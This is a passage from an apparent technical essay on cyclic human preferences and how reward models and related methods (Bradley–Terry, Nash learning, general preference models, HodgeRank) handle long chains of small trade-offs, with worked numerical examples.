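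Most of the people with cycles seemed to weigh small differences rather than ignore them. The additive difference model had stronger support for 31 of them and the threshold model for 4, while the evidence was undecided for the other 6. This counts against the literal three-stage procedure, although averaging the choices of someone whose threshold varied from trial to trial would also make their choices seem to change gradually. Whether people weigh small differences matters to a value learner, because someone who ignored the probabilities has given no opinion on whether the extra money was worth the lower chance of winning.

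### Using response times to find real cycles

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to distinguish errors from preferences. When two options are almost equally attractive, people answer more slowly and make more mistakes, so mistakes tend to be slow. Suppose someone usually chooses x over y. Their occasional choices of y are probably mistakes if they are slow. If those choices are fast, the person may prefer y on some occasions, and more strongly than they prefer x on others.

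Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit, they choose x within it on at least as many trials as y, and on more trials for at least one time limit. The proof assumes that errors average out to zero and that stronger preferences produce faster answers, but it doesn't otherwise assume any particular pattern of errors.

The adviser's case shows why this helps. Suppose that each day her nearest building is worth 2 to her, the next 1 and the farthest 0. She picks A over B on two days, each time by a margin of 1, and B over A on the third day by a margin of 2. She chooses faster when she picks B, so the condition fails and the method doesn't report a cycle. In general, if a person has a utility function on every trial, their average margin for A over C equals their average margin for A over B plus that for B over C. The averages therefore can't form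 a cycle, however much the person's tastes vary.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing datasets. In the first, 60 people each made 960 choices between gambles. In the second, 30 people in a brain scanner chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. For every possible loop of gambles, such as x, y, z and back to x, they checked whether the condition settled the person's preference at each step. It did for 21 per cent of the loops in the first dataset and 54 per cent in the second. On average, 19 per cent of a person's settled loops were real cycles in the first dataset and 14 per cent in the second. Individual shares ranged from 2 to 40 per cent in the first and from 0 to 50 per cent in the second.

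The method also confirmed only some of the cycles that Tversky's test would have counted, on average 19 per cent in the first dataset and 40 per cent in the second. The rest could have been errors or real cycles. Participant 26 in the scanner study chose y₁ over y₂ 55 per cent of the time, y₂ over y₃ 80 per cent, and y₃ over y₁ 60 per cent, but the response times didn't confirm the last preference. Participant 27 had similar percentages, and the response times confirmed all three preferences.

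Many of the most common real cycles were short chains of small trade-offs that one large trade-off then undid. In one from the first dataset, people twice accepted $1.27 less for an extra 1/24 chance of winning. They then gave up the extra 2/24 chance to get the $2.54 back, which returned them to the gamble they started with. A common cycle in the scanner study ran the other way, as in Tversky's experiment. People gave up a little probability for a little more money three times, then preferred to reverse all three trades at once. A learner therefore can't assume that people always neglect the same dimension when they take small steps.

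These results are strong evidence that some cycles don't come from careless answers or changing moods, but weaker evidence that the people who cycle have thought about their preferences and stand by them. Someone who takes the higher payoff whenever two chances look alike may answer quickly because the rule is easy to apply rather than because the preference is strong. Researchers using the method could then count as a real preference what Voorhoeve and Binmore would consider a shortcut that the person should reconsider.

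### From five gambles to a thousand steps

Nearly all this evidence comes from sets of five gambles, which form chains of at most four steps. The longest series was Tversky's set of ten college applicants, and his students compared each pair only once. These experiments involved neither a long series of tiny steps nor trade-offs between the intensity and duration of pain.

There is some reason to expect the same pattern in longer series. Tversky saw more of it when the steps in probability were smaller. Lengthening a series also moves its ends further apart without changing the difference between neighbours, so people who judge close pairs differently from distant ones have more opportunity to contradict themselves.

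The stakes in Tversky's experiment, however, were much lower than in the pain spectrum. The expected values of his best and worst gambles differed by 37 cents, so a participant lost almost nothing by using a shortcut. People might think harder about a lifetime of pain. Cycles also seem to depend on what people are choosing between. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that other researchers have found cycles in choices between consumer products and between payments at different times, but that the evidence is less robust for choices between medical treatments, which are closer to the pain spectrum.

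Temkin estimates that the great majority of his listeners gave both of the answers that lead to a cycle, whereas fewer than half of the participants in the gamble studies showed good evidence of one. But some of Temkin's listeners might have rejected one of the trades if he had taken them through the series.

An experiment could test this. Asking a person about every pair in a series of 21 options, 20 times each, would require 4,200 answers, which helps explain why researchers use short series. Asking only about the 20 neighbouring pairs and the pair made up of the first and last options would require 420, fewer than half as many as each person gave in the larger of the two datasets that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used.

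## What reward models do with chained comparisons

A psychologist who suspects a cycle asks people to compare the two ends of a series as well as the steps between them. The standard way of training an AI on people's preferences doesn't require anyone to compare the ends, because the fitted model predicts every missing comparison.

### From comparisons to scores

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the three stages of the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a language model on good example answers. Then they ask people to choose between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

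The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option i a score rᵢ. The probability that a person prefers i to j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i ≻ j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Conversely, if a share p of people prefer i to j, the difference in scores that fits their answers is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

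Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They do this by maximising the log-likelihood, the sum of ln σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all the comparisons. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the push is larger when the model had given that choice a low probability. In practice, a neural network calculates each score from the text of the answer, so training adjusts the network rather than a list of scores.

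Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, calculates scores from the language model's own probabilities instead of training a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so it fills in missing comparisons in the same way.

### A dial with eleven settings

Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 10, and 60 per cent of people prefer the higher of any two neighbouring settings. Nobody compares settings that are further apart. The best-fitting score then rises at each step by

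ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405.

Setting 10 therefore scores 4.05 more than setting 0. Since σ(4.05) = 0.983, the model predicts that 98.3 per cent of people prefer 10 to 0, although the majority at each step was modest and nobody has compared those two settings directly.

The last stage of training uses this prediction to adjust the language model. In theory, the adjusted model picks each option with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model picks all eleven settings equally often. If β is 1, the adjusted model picks setting 10 about 34 per cent of the time and setting 0 less than 1 per cent. If β is 0.1, it picks setting 10 about 98 per cent of the time.

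A Bradley–Terry model fitted only to the choices Tversky's first participant made within the four pairs of neighbouring gambles predicts that the participant would choose a over e 99.7 per cent of the time, but the participant did so 15 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that some people do compare the ends of the dial, and only 5 per cent of them prefer 10 to 0. Let there be m comparisons of each neighbouring pair and w direct comparisons of 10 with 0. Every step plays the same part in these data, so the best-fitting score changes by the same amount, d, at each step. The log-likelihood is

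L(d) = 10m[0.6 ln σ(d) + 0.4 ln σ(−d)] + w[0.05 ln σ(10d) + 0.95 ln σ(−10d)].

Its slope is

L′(d) = 10m[0.6 − σ(d)] + 10w[0.05 − σ(10d)].

At d = 0 both σ terms equal 0.5, so the slope is 10(0.1m − 0.45w). L has a single peak, which lies above zero exactly when its slope at zero is positive. The fitted score therefore still rises along the dial if

0.1m > 0.45w,

or, in other words, if each neighbouring pair has more than 4.5 times as many comparisons as the ends. On a dial with n steps, n replaces 10 throughout and the condition stays the same.

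The table shows the fitted model's predictions when each neighbouring pair has 100 comparisons.

| Direct comparisons of 10 with 0 | Predicted share preferring the higher neighbour | Predicted share preferring 10 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 53% | 76% |
| 22 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 48% | 29% |
| 100 | 46% | 19% |
| *People's actual answers* | *60%* | *5%* |

People hold the same views in every row, and only how often they were asked about the ends changes. That alone reverses the "preference" the model learns. In the last row, the model's ranking is also the opposite of the majority's at all ten steps.

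A few direct comparisons have a large influence because each one affects every step, while a comparison between neighbours affects only one. On a dial with 1,000 steps, 100 direct comparisons can outweigh nearly 450 comparisons at every step, or about 450,000 in all. If the commuter says yes to each of 200 doughnuts and no once to the whole year of them, his answers balance exactly and the model gives all 201 options the same score. A second no would make the score fall with each added doughnut.

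But when the local judgments do outweigh the comparisons of the two ends, a longer chain makes the model's wrong prediction more confident. With 100 comparisons of each neighbouring pair and 10 of the ends, the model predicts that 76 per cent of people prefer the top setting of a ten-step dial to 0. With the same numbers on a 1,000-step dial, it predicts that all but about two people in a billion prefer the top setting, although 95 per cent of those who compared it with 0 chose 0.

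A general result explains this dependence on sampling. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a fitted Bradley–Terry model reproduces how often each option wins, on average, against the other options in the sample, but not necessarily the result of any particular comparison. They also prove that if no set of scores fits people's preferences perfectly, the best-fitting scores change with the sample. Similarly, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a cycle of three options in which the reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. Tversky's first participant compared every pair of gambles equally often, and each gamble won between 46 and 54 per cent of its comparisons, so scores fitted to all of those answers would be almost equal.

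### Cycles and pooled answers

More data can't make a single score fit the dial, because differences between scores always add up to zero around a loop. The log-odds add up to 4.05 going from 0 to 10, and going straight back to 0 adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, for a total of 7.0. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give the simplest example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. If two thirds of people prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds y₂ to y₃, and two thirds y₃ to y₁, the log-odds add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

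The majorities in that example can form a cycle even if no individual has cyclic preferences. This happens if a third of people hold each of the three rankings that the adviser switched between from day to day. Such a cycle is called a Condorcet cycle. The training data for reward models can contain these cycles because developers usually pool the answers of many people.

Pooling people's answers over a long chain can produce a preference that every one of them rejects. Suppose 100 people consider a chain of 100 steps, and each refuses a different step and accepts the other 99. Each person's ranking can be transitive and place x₀ above x₁₀₀. Yet 99 per cent of people accept each step, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the steps predicts a preference for x₁₀₀ at odds of 99¹⁰⁰ to 1. Fitting a separate model to each person would fix this, given enough answers from each, but it wouldn't help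 with the self-torturer, who accepts every step.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) ask when a score can at least rank every pair of responses the way most people do. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a score exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that every cycle of more than three responses contains a cycle of three. On the dial, the first setting above 0 that most people rank below 0 forms a cycle with 0 and the setting just before it.

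The expected frequency of such cycles depends on how people are assumed to rank responses. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6 per cent of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that, with at least three people, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that people draw their rankings at random, and it limits how much more likely the best responses are to come first than the worst. Real responses can differ in quality far more than those limits allow. A single cycle among thousands of responses may also involve only responses that nobody would want.

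Whether a reward model encounters a cycle also depends on how finely it distinguishes responses. Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable error into error from treating different responses as the same and error from cycles that no score can fit. A more detailed description of the responses reduces the first kind but can increase the second, because it adds comparisons that the model has to fit. In experiments with invented data and with people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If a model described the dial too coarsely to distinguish neighbouring settings, it would lose the local judgments but keep the judgment between the two ends. That would protect the self-torturer, but only by accident, and the same model would miss small differences that people care about.

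### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a preference model, which takes two responses together and directly predicts how many people prefer one to the other. Such a model can represent a cycle because its predictions for different pairs don't have to fit a single ranking.

When there is no highest score to aim for, training needs another way to choose a response. Nash learning treats the choice as a game in which two players each name a response and the one that people prefer wins. The aim is to find a policy, meaning a probability for each response, that no other policy beats more than half the time. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

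Take a dial with only three settings. Let 60 per cent of people prefer 1 to 0, 60 per cent prefer 2 to 1, and 95 per cent prefer 0 to 2. Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of choosing each setting. In equilibrium each setting must break even against the mixture, so its leads over 50 per cent must cancel its deficits:

- Setting 0: −0.1p₁ + 0.45p₂ = 0
- Setting 1: 0.1p₀ − 0.1p₂ = 0
- Setting 2: −0.45p₀ + 0.1p₁ = 0

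The second equation gives p₀ = p₂, and the others give p₁ = 4.5p₀. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the policy chooses setting 1 about 69 per cent of the time and settings 0 and 2 about 15 per cent each. Each setting's probability is proportional to the size of the majority between the other two, so the large majority between settings 0 and 2 makes setting 1, which lies between them, the most likely choice. If all three majorities were equal, each setting would be chosen a third of the time.

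For a longer chain, the answer depends on what people think about settings in the middle. Suppose, on the dial from 0 to 10, 60 per cent prefer the higher setting when two settings are one or two steps apart, and 60 per cent prefer the lower one when they are further apart. The Nash policy then chooses each of the settings 0 to 4 a fifth of the time, because each beats two of the others and loses to two. Setting 5 beats 3 and 4 but loses to 0, 1 and 2, and settings above 5 do no better. Making the dial longer doesn't change the policy. If people accepted increases of up to 100 steps on Quinn's dial, the policy would choose settings 0 to 200 equally often and never choose a higher one.

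Much of this advantage over the single score comes from having asked about every pair. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all 55 pairs on the short dial would also avoid the top, ranking 0, 1 and 2 joint first because each beats eight of the other ten settings. If people compared only neighbouring settings, the preference model would have to extrapolate to the ends. Munos and colleagues argue that preference models depend less than reward models on which pairs people compared, but they accept that some dependence remains when data are limited.

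A Nash policy also tends to choose at random among several responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, it settles on a single response exactly when that response wins a majority against each of the others. This can happen even if the others form a cycle. In one of their examples, three responses beat each other in a circle, but 53, 52 and 51 per cent of people prefer a fourth response to them, so the policy always gives the fourth. In the self-torturer's case, every setting loses to the next one up and the last loses to 0, so the policy must choose at random.

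Munos and colleagues see a benefit in this when people disagree. If three groups of nearly equal size favour different responses, maximising the reward leads to a single response, and a tiny change in the size of the groups can switch it to another. The same change shifts the Nash probabilities only slightly, and each group's favoured response is still given some of the time. This is a good argument when a chatbot's users disagree, but a weaker one for a man with a single dial, because he will live with whichever setting comes up.

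A Nash policy guards against the worst possible opponent. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) questions whether improving a language model requires such pessimism.

In practice, Nash learning has given mixed results. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise texts and used a larger language model as the judge. The judge preferred summaries from their best version to those from a model trained on rewards 59.8 per cent of the time, but preferred those from another version only 14.8 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues say they ran these experiments to show that the method works on language models, not that it is better. The experiments also don't show how the method handles cycles, because they didn't build any into the task.

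### Models with room for a cycle

A preference model that reads two responses together has to run once for each pair, which is slow when there are many responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general preference model that processes each response only once and gives it a list of numbers instead of a single score.

In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, which place the response at some angle on a circle. The log-odds that one response beats another are proportional to the sine of the angle from the first to the second. A response therefore beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it, so three responses spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle. With longer lists, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

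Zhang and colleagues built four test sets in which the preferences formed a cycle, because a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, decided each comparison. Their model predicted all the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got between 50 and 63 per cent right. The Bradley–Terry model could have scored at most 67 per cent, because any ranking of three options in a cycle gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

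The general preference model also did better than Bradley–Terry on ordinary comparisons. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, its best average with a small base model was 82.3 per cent, against 74.9 per cent for Bradley–Terry. With a larger base model, the scores were closer, at 91.9 and 90.6 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of model to train a chatbot, the version trained with the general preference model won more often but also gave longer answers. After a correction for length, the Bradley–Terry version did better in ten of twelve comparisons.

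This model's prediction for the ends of a chain can be almost arbitrary if nobody has compared them. Suppose again that 60 per cent of people prefer the higher of two neighbouring settings, and let the log-odds equal the sine. An angle of about 24 degrees between neighbours fits these answers exactly. Ten such steps turn through about 240 degrees, so the model predicts that only 30 per cent of people prefer 10 to 0. On a dial with 19 steps, it predicts that 73 per cent prefer the top. An angle of about 156 degrees fits the same answers, but over ten steps it predicts that 70 per cent prefer 10 to 0. These predictions come from the geometry of the circle, not from any comparisons of distant settings.

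Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out another weakness. If the lists have a fixed length, some cycles leave no room for a further option that beats every member of the cycle. They therefore combine the two models:

log-odds of i over j = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cyclic term,

where the cyclic term comes from a general preference model. An option that beats all the others can simply have a high score r. This is close in spirit to Hodge decomposition, a method for splitting comparison data into a ranking and the cycles left over.

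In a test with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all, the combined model learned to pick out the fourth faster than the general preference model and ended with higher accuracy. The gains were smaller on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can find the best of several answers. With a small base model, the combined version averaged 57.6 per cent, against 56.4 for the best general preference model and 55.9 for Bradley–Terry. With a larger base model, it averaged 71.0 per cent, against 70.1 for both of the others. Huang and colleagues also found that the cyclic term didn't meet a condition their theory requires, so it may have captured some of the ordinary ranking.

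Comparisons between neighbouring settings can't show how much of the 0.405 at each step of the dial comes from the score and how much from the cycle. The combined model predicts that 98 per cent prefer 10 to 0 if it is all score, but may predict 30 per cent if it is all cycle.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a general preference model to reward a language model as it keeps producing new answers during training. It treats the preference model's dimensions separately and adjusts their weights when training starts to drift.

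### Moving from one option to the next

Koriyama and Liang avoid both scores and games. Their method starts from a current answer x and moves to another answer y with a probability proportional to

(starting probability of y) × e^(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. Repeating this many times gives a Markov chain, a random process in which each move depends only on the present position. The share of time that the process spends on each answer in the long run becomes the new policy.

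They illustrate the method with three annotators whose rankings form a Condorcet cycle. The Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time, so an annotator who keeps asking for new answers needs three attempts on average to get their favourite. If the system instead always moves to the answer that most of the annotators prefer to the last one, it goes around the cycle and reaches the favourite in two attempts on average. This works well for someone who stops at their favourite. But the self-torturer always prefers the next setting up, so a system that kept offering him settings he prefers to his present one would take him up the dial.

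Koriyama and Liang measure how far preferences are from fitting any single score. Their measure is the largest total around a loop of three options, the same kind of sum that came to 2.08 above. They prove that when this number is small, their method and Nash learning give nearly the same policy, and both stay close to a policy based on each answer's average support. In a simulation with 20 options, the two methods gave almost the same policy, which differed visibly from the reward-based one.

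This measure can be small for a long chain, even if the chain ends somewhere that people hate. Suppose 51 per cent of people accept each step of a 1,000-step dial, but only 5 per cent prefer the top setting to 0. A score that falls by 0.003 at each step fits the end-to-end judgment and predicts that 49.9 per cent accept each step. It gets the majority wrong at every step, but its predictions are off by only about one percentage point. So a single score can match people's rejection of the far end and lose very little accuracy, provided that the data include that rejection.

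*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a study of how language models rank people for social services, describes an older method, Rank Centrality, as a Markov chain built from observed comparisons. The chain moves only between options that people have compared, and it moves to an option more often the more people prefer it. On the ten-step dial with only neighbouring settings compared, the chain spends 1.5 times as long at each setting as at the one below. It therefore spends about 34 per cent of its time at setting 10, the same share as the reward-trained model with β = 1.

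If we add the direct comparison and give it the same weight as the others, the process climbs the dial and then usually drops from 10 straight back to 0. It now spends 11 per cent of its time at 0 and 3 per cent at 10. But on a dial with 1,000 steps, it would spend almost equal time at every setting except the last few, so it would be above 500 nearly half the time. The direct comparison covers only the top and bottom settings, so it gives no information about whether people would accept 500.

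### How often comparison data contain cycles

Good measurements of cycles in human comparison data are scarce. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Zhang and colleagues constructed the cycles in their test sets from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback, so their test sets don't show how common cycles are. Most recent measurements are of language models acting as judges. These measurements matter because developers increasingly use such judges to produce or check training data.

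*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had several models compare long answers to questions. Among sets of three answers that could reveal a cycle, GPT-4o's judgments were cyclic in 4.7 per cent, Llama-4's in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3 per cent. Random choices would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. A judge with a fixed ranking that gets each comparison wrong with probability e produces a cycle with probability e(1 − e). Error rates of about 5, 14 and 19 per cent would therefore explain all three figures without any cyclic preferences.

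A judge's answers, like a person's, can also vary because it switches between several rankings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) stresses that neither errors nor switching shows that a judge is irrational. Simple counts of violations can mislead in another way. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that if a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, a count records the same violation whether the judge prefers A to C 49 per cent of the time or never. The paper proposes a graded measure instead.

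Some of the cycles come from the order in which researchers present the options. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the preferences of 20 models and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 on a set of Quora questions. Models that tended to favour an option because of its position, first or second, had more cycles. Leaving out the six models with the most position bias weakened the correlation between capability and cycles to −0.60.

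*Can LLMs Rank?* cites a finding that judges' preferences cycle more often when the items are close in quality. In a long chain, almost all the comparisons are between such items. But most studies count cycles among three items, and random triples from a long series rarely include both a pair of neighbours and a distant option. Low cycle rates in these studies are therefore weak evidence that preferences would stay transitive over a chain of a thousand steps.

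Developers who find cycles often treat them as noise. *ELSPR* (2025) removes non-transitive judgments from the data used to train model judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry model and corrects or down-weights comparisons in a cycle if they contradict a trusted reward model. Its mixture of human and AI labelling agreed with human judgments on objective questions 93 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for human labelling alone, so the cleaning process as a whole seems useful. On the dial, however, a trusted model trained mostly on comparisons between neighbouring settings would score setting 10 highest, and the process would mark for correction the answers of people who said they preferred 0.

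## Finding a cycle and deciding which judgment to give up

*Skywork-Reward-V2* settles conflicts between comparisons by favoring one model's judgments over the answers that contradict them. A learner without a model it can rely on needs a way to measure how badly a set of comparisons conflicts and a reason to give up one judgment rather than another. Mathematics helps a great deal with measuring the conflict, but much less with choosing which judgment to give up.

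### Splitting comparisons into a ranking and a remainder

HodgeRank is a method for measuring how cyclic a set of comparisons is. In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) treat options as points and each comparison as a flow along the line between two points. The size of the flow is the strength of the preference, measured, for example, by the log-odds of people's answers. If the comparisons are consistent, the flows around any loop add up to zero, just as someone who walks a loop back to their starting point has climbed exactly as far as they descended.

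HodgeRank looks for the heights that fit best. It gives each option i a score sᵢ, and chooses the scores that minimise

Σ wᵢⱼ (sⱼ − sᵢ − Yᵢⱼ)²,

where Yᵢⱼ is the strength with which people prefer j to i, and wᵢⱼ is the number of times they compared the two. The differences in score are the part of the data that fits a ranking. Whatever remains is cyclic, and at every option as much of it flows in as flows out, so it favours no option overall. The Bradley–Terry fit also produces scores, but it assumes a particular pattern of errors. *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (2021), which proposes HodgeRank for combining people's rankings of others in their community, points out that the method assumes nothing about how errors are distributed. It does assume that strengths of preference are meaningful numbers.

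A dial has settings from 0 to 10. People prefer each setting to the one below it with strength 0.4, but prefer 0 to 10 with strength 3. (In log-odds, these are close to the 60 and 95 per cent majorities on the dial used to test reward models.) The ten steps up the dial add up to 4, and the jump back to 0 adds 3, for a total of 7. Differences between scores add up to zero around any loop, so the cyclic part must account for all 7. Its sum of squares is smallest when the total is split equally among the 11 comparisons, which gives each 7/11, or about 0.636.

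| Comparison | Strength | Part that fits a ranking | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each setting over the one below it | 0.4 | −0.236 | 0.636 |
| 0 over 10 | 3 | 2.364 | 0.636 |

The fitted score therefore falls by 0.236 at each of the ten steps, which puts 0 ahead of 10 by 2.364. The ranking reverses all ten local judgments, as it does in the reward model with equal numbers of every comparison.

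Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Here the cyclic part accounts for 4.45 of the 10.6 total squared strength, or 42 per cent, so anyone using the scores should be wary of them. The certificate is even worse with yes-or-no answers. If every answer counts as a strength of 1, the strengths around the loop add up to 11, the cyclic part accounts for every comparison in full, and all 11 settings get the same score.

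A large remainder doesn't show where the cycle came from. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and infers that most of the cycles were noise. Jiang and colleagues think cycles may instead be an inherent feature of the data, since a group's preferences can be cyclic without anyone making a mistake, and so can the preferences of an individual who judges by several criteria.

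Random error does not explain the dial's total of 7 well. If each of the 11 comparisons had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4, as large as the steps, the total around the loop would have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so 7 would be more than five standard deviations from zero. But an error of 0.7 in the same direction at every step would fully explain the total. A learner that finds a large total around a long loop should therefore look for something that affects every step in the same way, or for a real change in what people care about.

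### Cycles that no triple reveals

Many tests of transitivity examine three options at a time. Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part of the data into local cycles, which show up in triples, and global cycles, which appear only around longer loops. They draw six options whose comparisons are consistent on every triangle but not around the loop of all six.

They illustrate the difference with food. Gourmets may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The cycles then occur mostly among close items, so the ranking is reliable for distant items but not for close ones.

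The dial has the opposite problem. People have compared only neighbouring settings and the two ends, so they have not compared all three pairs for any three settings. A test that checks triples will therefore report no cycles, and HodgeRank classifies the whole remainder as global.

Comparing every setting with 0 fixes this, as long as people always give a definite answer. Since they prefer 1 to 0 but rank 10 below 0, some setting above 1 must be the first that they rank below 0. That setting, the one just before it and 0 form a cycle of three. This argument uses only the direction of each answer. If we also use the strength of each preference, the totals around the nine triangles formed by 0 and two neighbouring settings add up to 7, because every comparison that two triangles share cancels out. At least one triangle must therefore have a total of at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

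Indecision can still hide the cycle if we check only three settings at a time. Quinn supposed that no test could find the first setting the self-torturer ranks below 0, so the self-torturer may say "I can't tell" when comparing some settings with 0. If he prefers settings 1 to 3 to 0, can't decide between 0 and settings 4 to 7, and prefers 0 to any setting from 8 up, no three settings form a cycle. The shortest cycle runs from 0 to 3, up one setting at a time to 8, and back to 0, so it includes seven settings.

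The other danger is a badly chosen reference point. Suppose people compare every setting with an option outside the series that beats them all, such as having $10 million and no device. In each triple made up of this option and two settings, the outside option comes first and the two settings follow in some order, so the answers are transitive even though the settings still form a cycle. The cycle would still show up in the strengths, because their totals around these triangles add up to 7 as before. Jiang and colleagues prove that if strengths add up to zero around every triangle, and the triangles fill in every loop, then there are no cycles of greater length either. They warn that no such result holds if the triples are merely transitive, as they are here.

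Whether a cycle counts as local or global thus depends partly on which questions people have answered. Once they have compared every pair, the global part is always zero. In that case, if every pair has equal weight, an option's score is its average lead over all the options, counting its lead over itself as zero. This is a version of the Borda count from voting theory. Huang and colleagues use a continuous form of the same split for their combined reward model, requiring the cyclic part of each response's leads to average zero over all possible responses. An option's score therefore depends on which alternatives are in the set.

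### Preferences as arrows

Aird and Shovelain proposed a related method in 2020 for options that vary smoothly. According to *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, they give each possible state, such as a level of wealth and security, an arrow pointing in the direction the person would like to move. These arrows form a vector field. If the field is the slope of some landscape, the landscape's height can serve as a utility function. If the field has curl, meaning that the arrows swirl, no landscape fits it. Aird and Shovelain suggest removing the curl with the Helmholtz decomposition, a counterpart of HodgeRank's split.

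Suppose a person's wish for more wealth has strength 3 + y, and their wish for more security has strength 3 + 2x, where x and y are the gains in wealth and security so far. Gaining a unit of wealth and then a unit of security is worth 3 + 5 = 8, while the opposite order is worth 3 + 4 = 7. The value of the final state therefore depends on the route, and a person who went out by the first route and returned by the second would seem to gain 1 despite ending where they began. On a disc centred on the starting point, the closest strengths that give the same value by every route are 3 + 1.5y for wealth and 3 + 1.5x for security. These are the slopes of the function 3x + 3y + 1.5xy, which equals 7.5 at the final state.

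This works well when the local judgments conflict with each other, but the self-torturer's don't. The settings on his dial form a line, and since all the arrows point upwards, they fit a landscape that rises all the way to setting 1,000. His rejection of 1,000 compares two distant points, so no arrow represents it. Removing the curl would therefore leave the chained conclusion unchanged.

### Making the fewest changes

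A learner could discard a few judgments and keep the rest, instead of adjusting every judgment slightly. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the blogger niplav draws an arrow between two options for each preference and looks for the complete, consistent ranking that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows. This is appealing because a person who has to become consistent would presumably want to give up as few judgments as possible.

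The later *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proves that this amounts to removing the smallest set of arrows that breaks every cycle and then filling in the missing comparisons. Finding such a set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case, whereas the time needed to compute HodgeRank's scores grows only with the cube of the number of options. Several answers are also often equally good. Averaged over all possible patterns of arrows, about 2.6 rankings tie for best with three options, and about 9.4 with five.

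If people have compared only the neighbours and the ends of the ten-step dial, counting how many judgments must change gives no guidance on which one to give up. Deleting any one of the 11 arrows breaks the cycle and leaves a complete ranking. One of the 11 rankings follows the chain and puts 10 at the top. Each of the other ten keeps the end-to-end judgment and rejects a different step.

The ten-to-one vote against the chain depends on how finely the dial is divided. If its makers had divided the same range into 1,000 steps, the vote would be 1,000 to one, although nobody would have learned anything more about the far end. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* suggests combining tied rankings with voting methods, or treating them like rival moral theories and using the Borda count. That doesn't work here either, because the 11 rankings list the settings in the same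 circular order and differ only in where they start. Each setting comes first once, second once, and so on, so the settings all tie, as they did when HodgeRank used bare answers.

Comparing every setting with 0 breaks the tie but can lead to an odd repair. Suppose people prefer settings 1 to 4 to 0, and prefer 0 to settings 5 to 10. The only single arrow whose removal breaks every cycle is the one between 4 and 5. The best ranking is then

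4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 0 ≻ 10 ≻ 9 ≻ 8 ≻ 7 ≻ 6 ≻ 5.

This keeps 18 of the 19 distinct comparisons (the comparison of 1 with 0 is also one of the steps). But it ranks the agony of setting 10 above the milder pain of setting 5. In Elson's picture, value rises to a peak and then falls, which would reverse all the steps beyond the peak. That changes more of the judgments but is far more believable.

Both methods can also overturn judgments that had nothing wrong with them. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* looks at groups of options that a person already ranks completely and consistently. In random samples with seven options, the fewest-changes method preserved an average of about 93 per cent of these rankings and HodgeRank about 83 per cent. If the options divide into two groups and the person prefers everything in the first to everything in the second, the fewest-changes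 method always keeps the first group above the second. HodgeRank did so in every case tested, but there is no proof that it always will.

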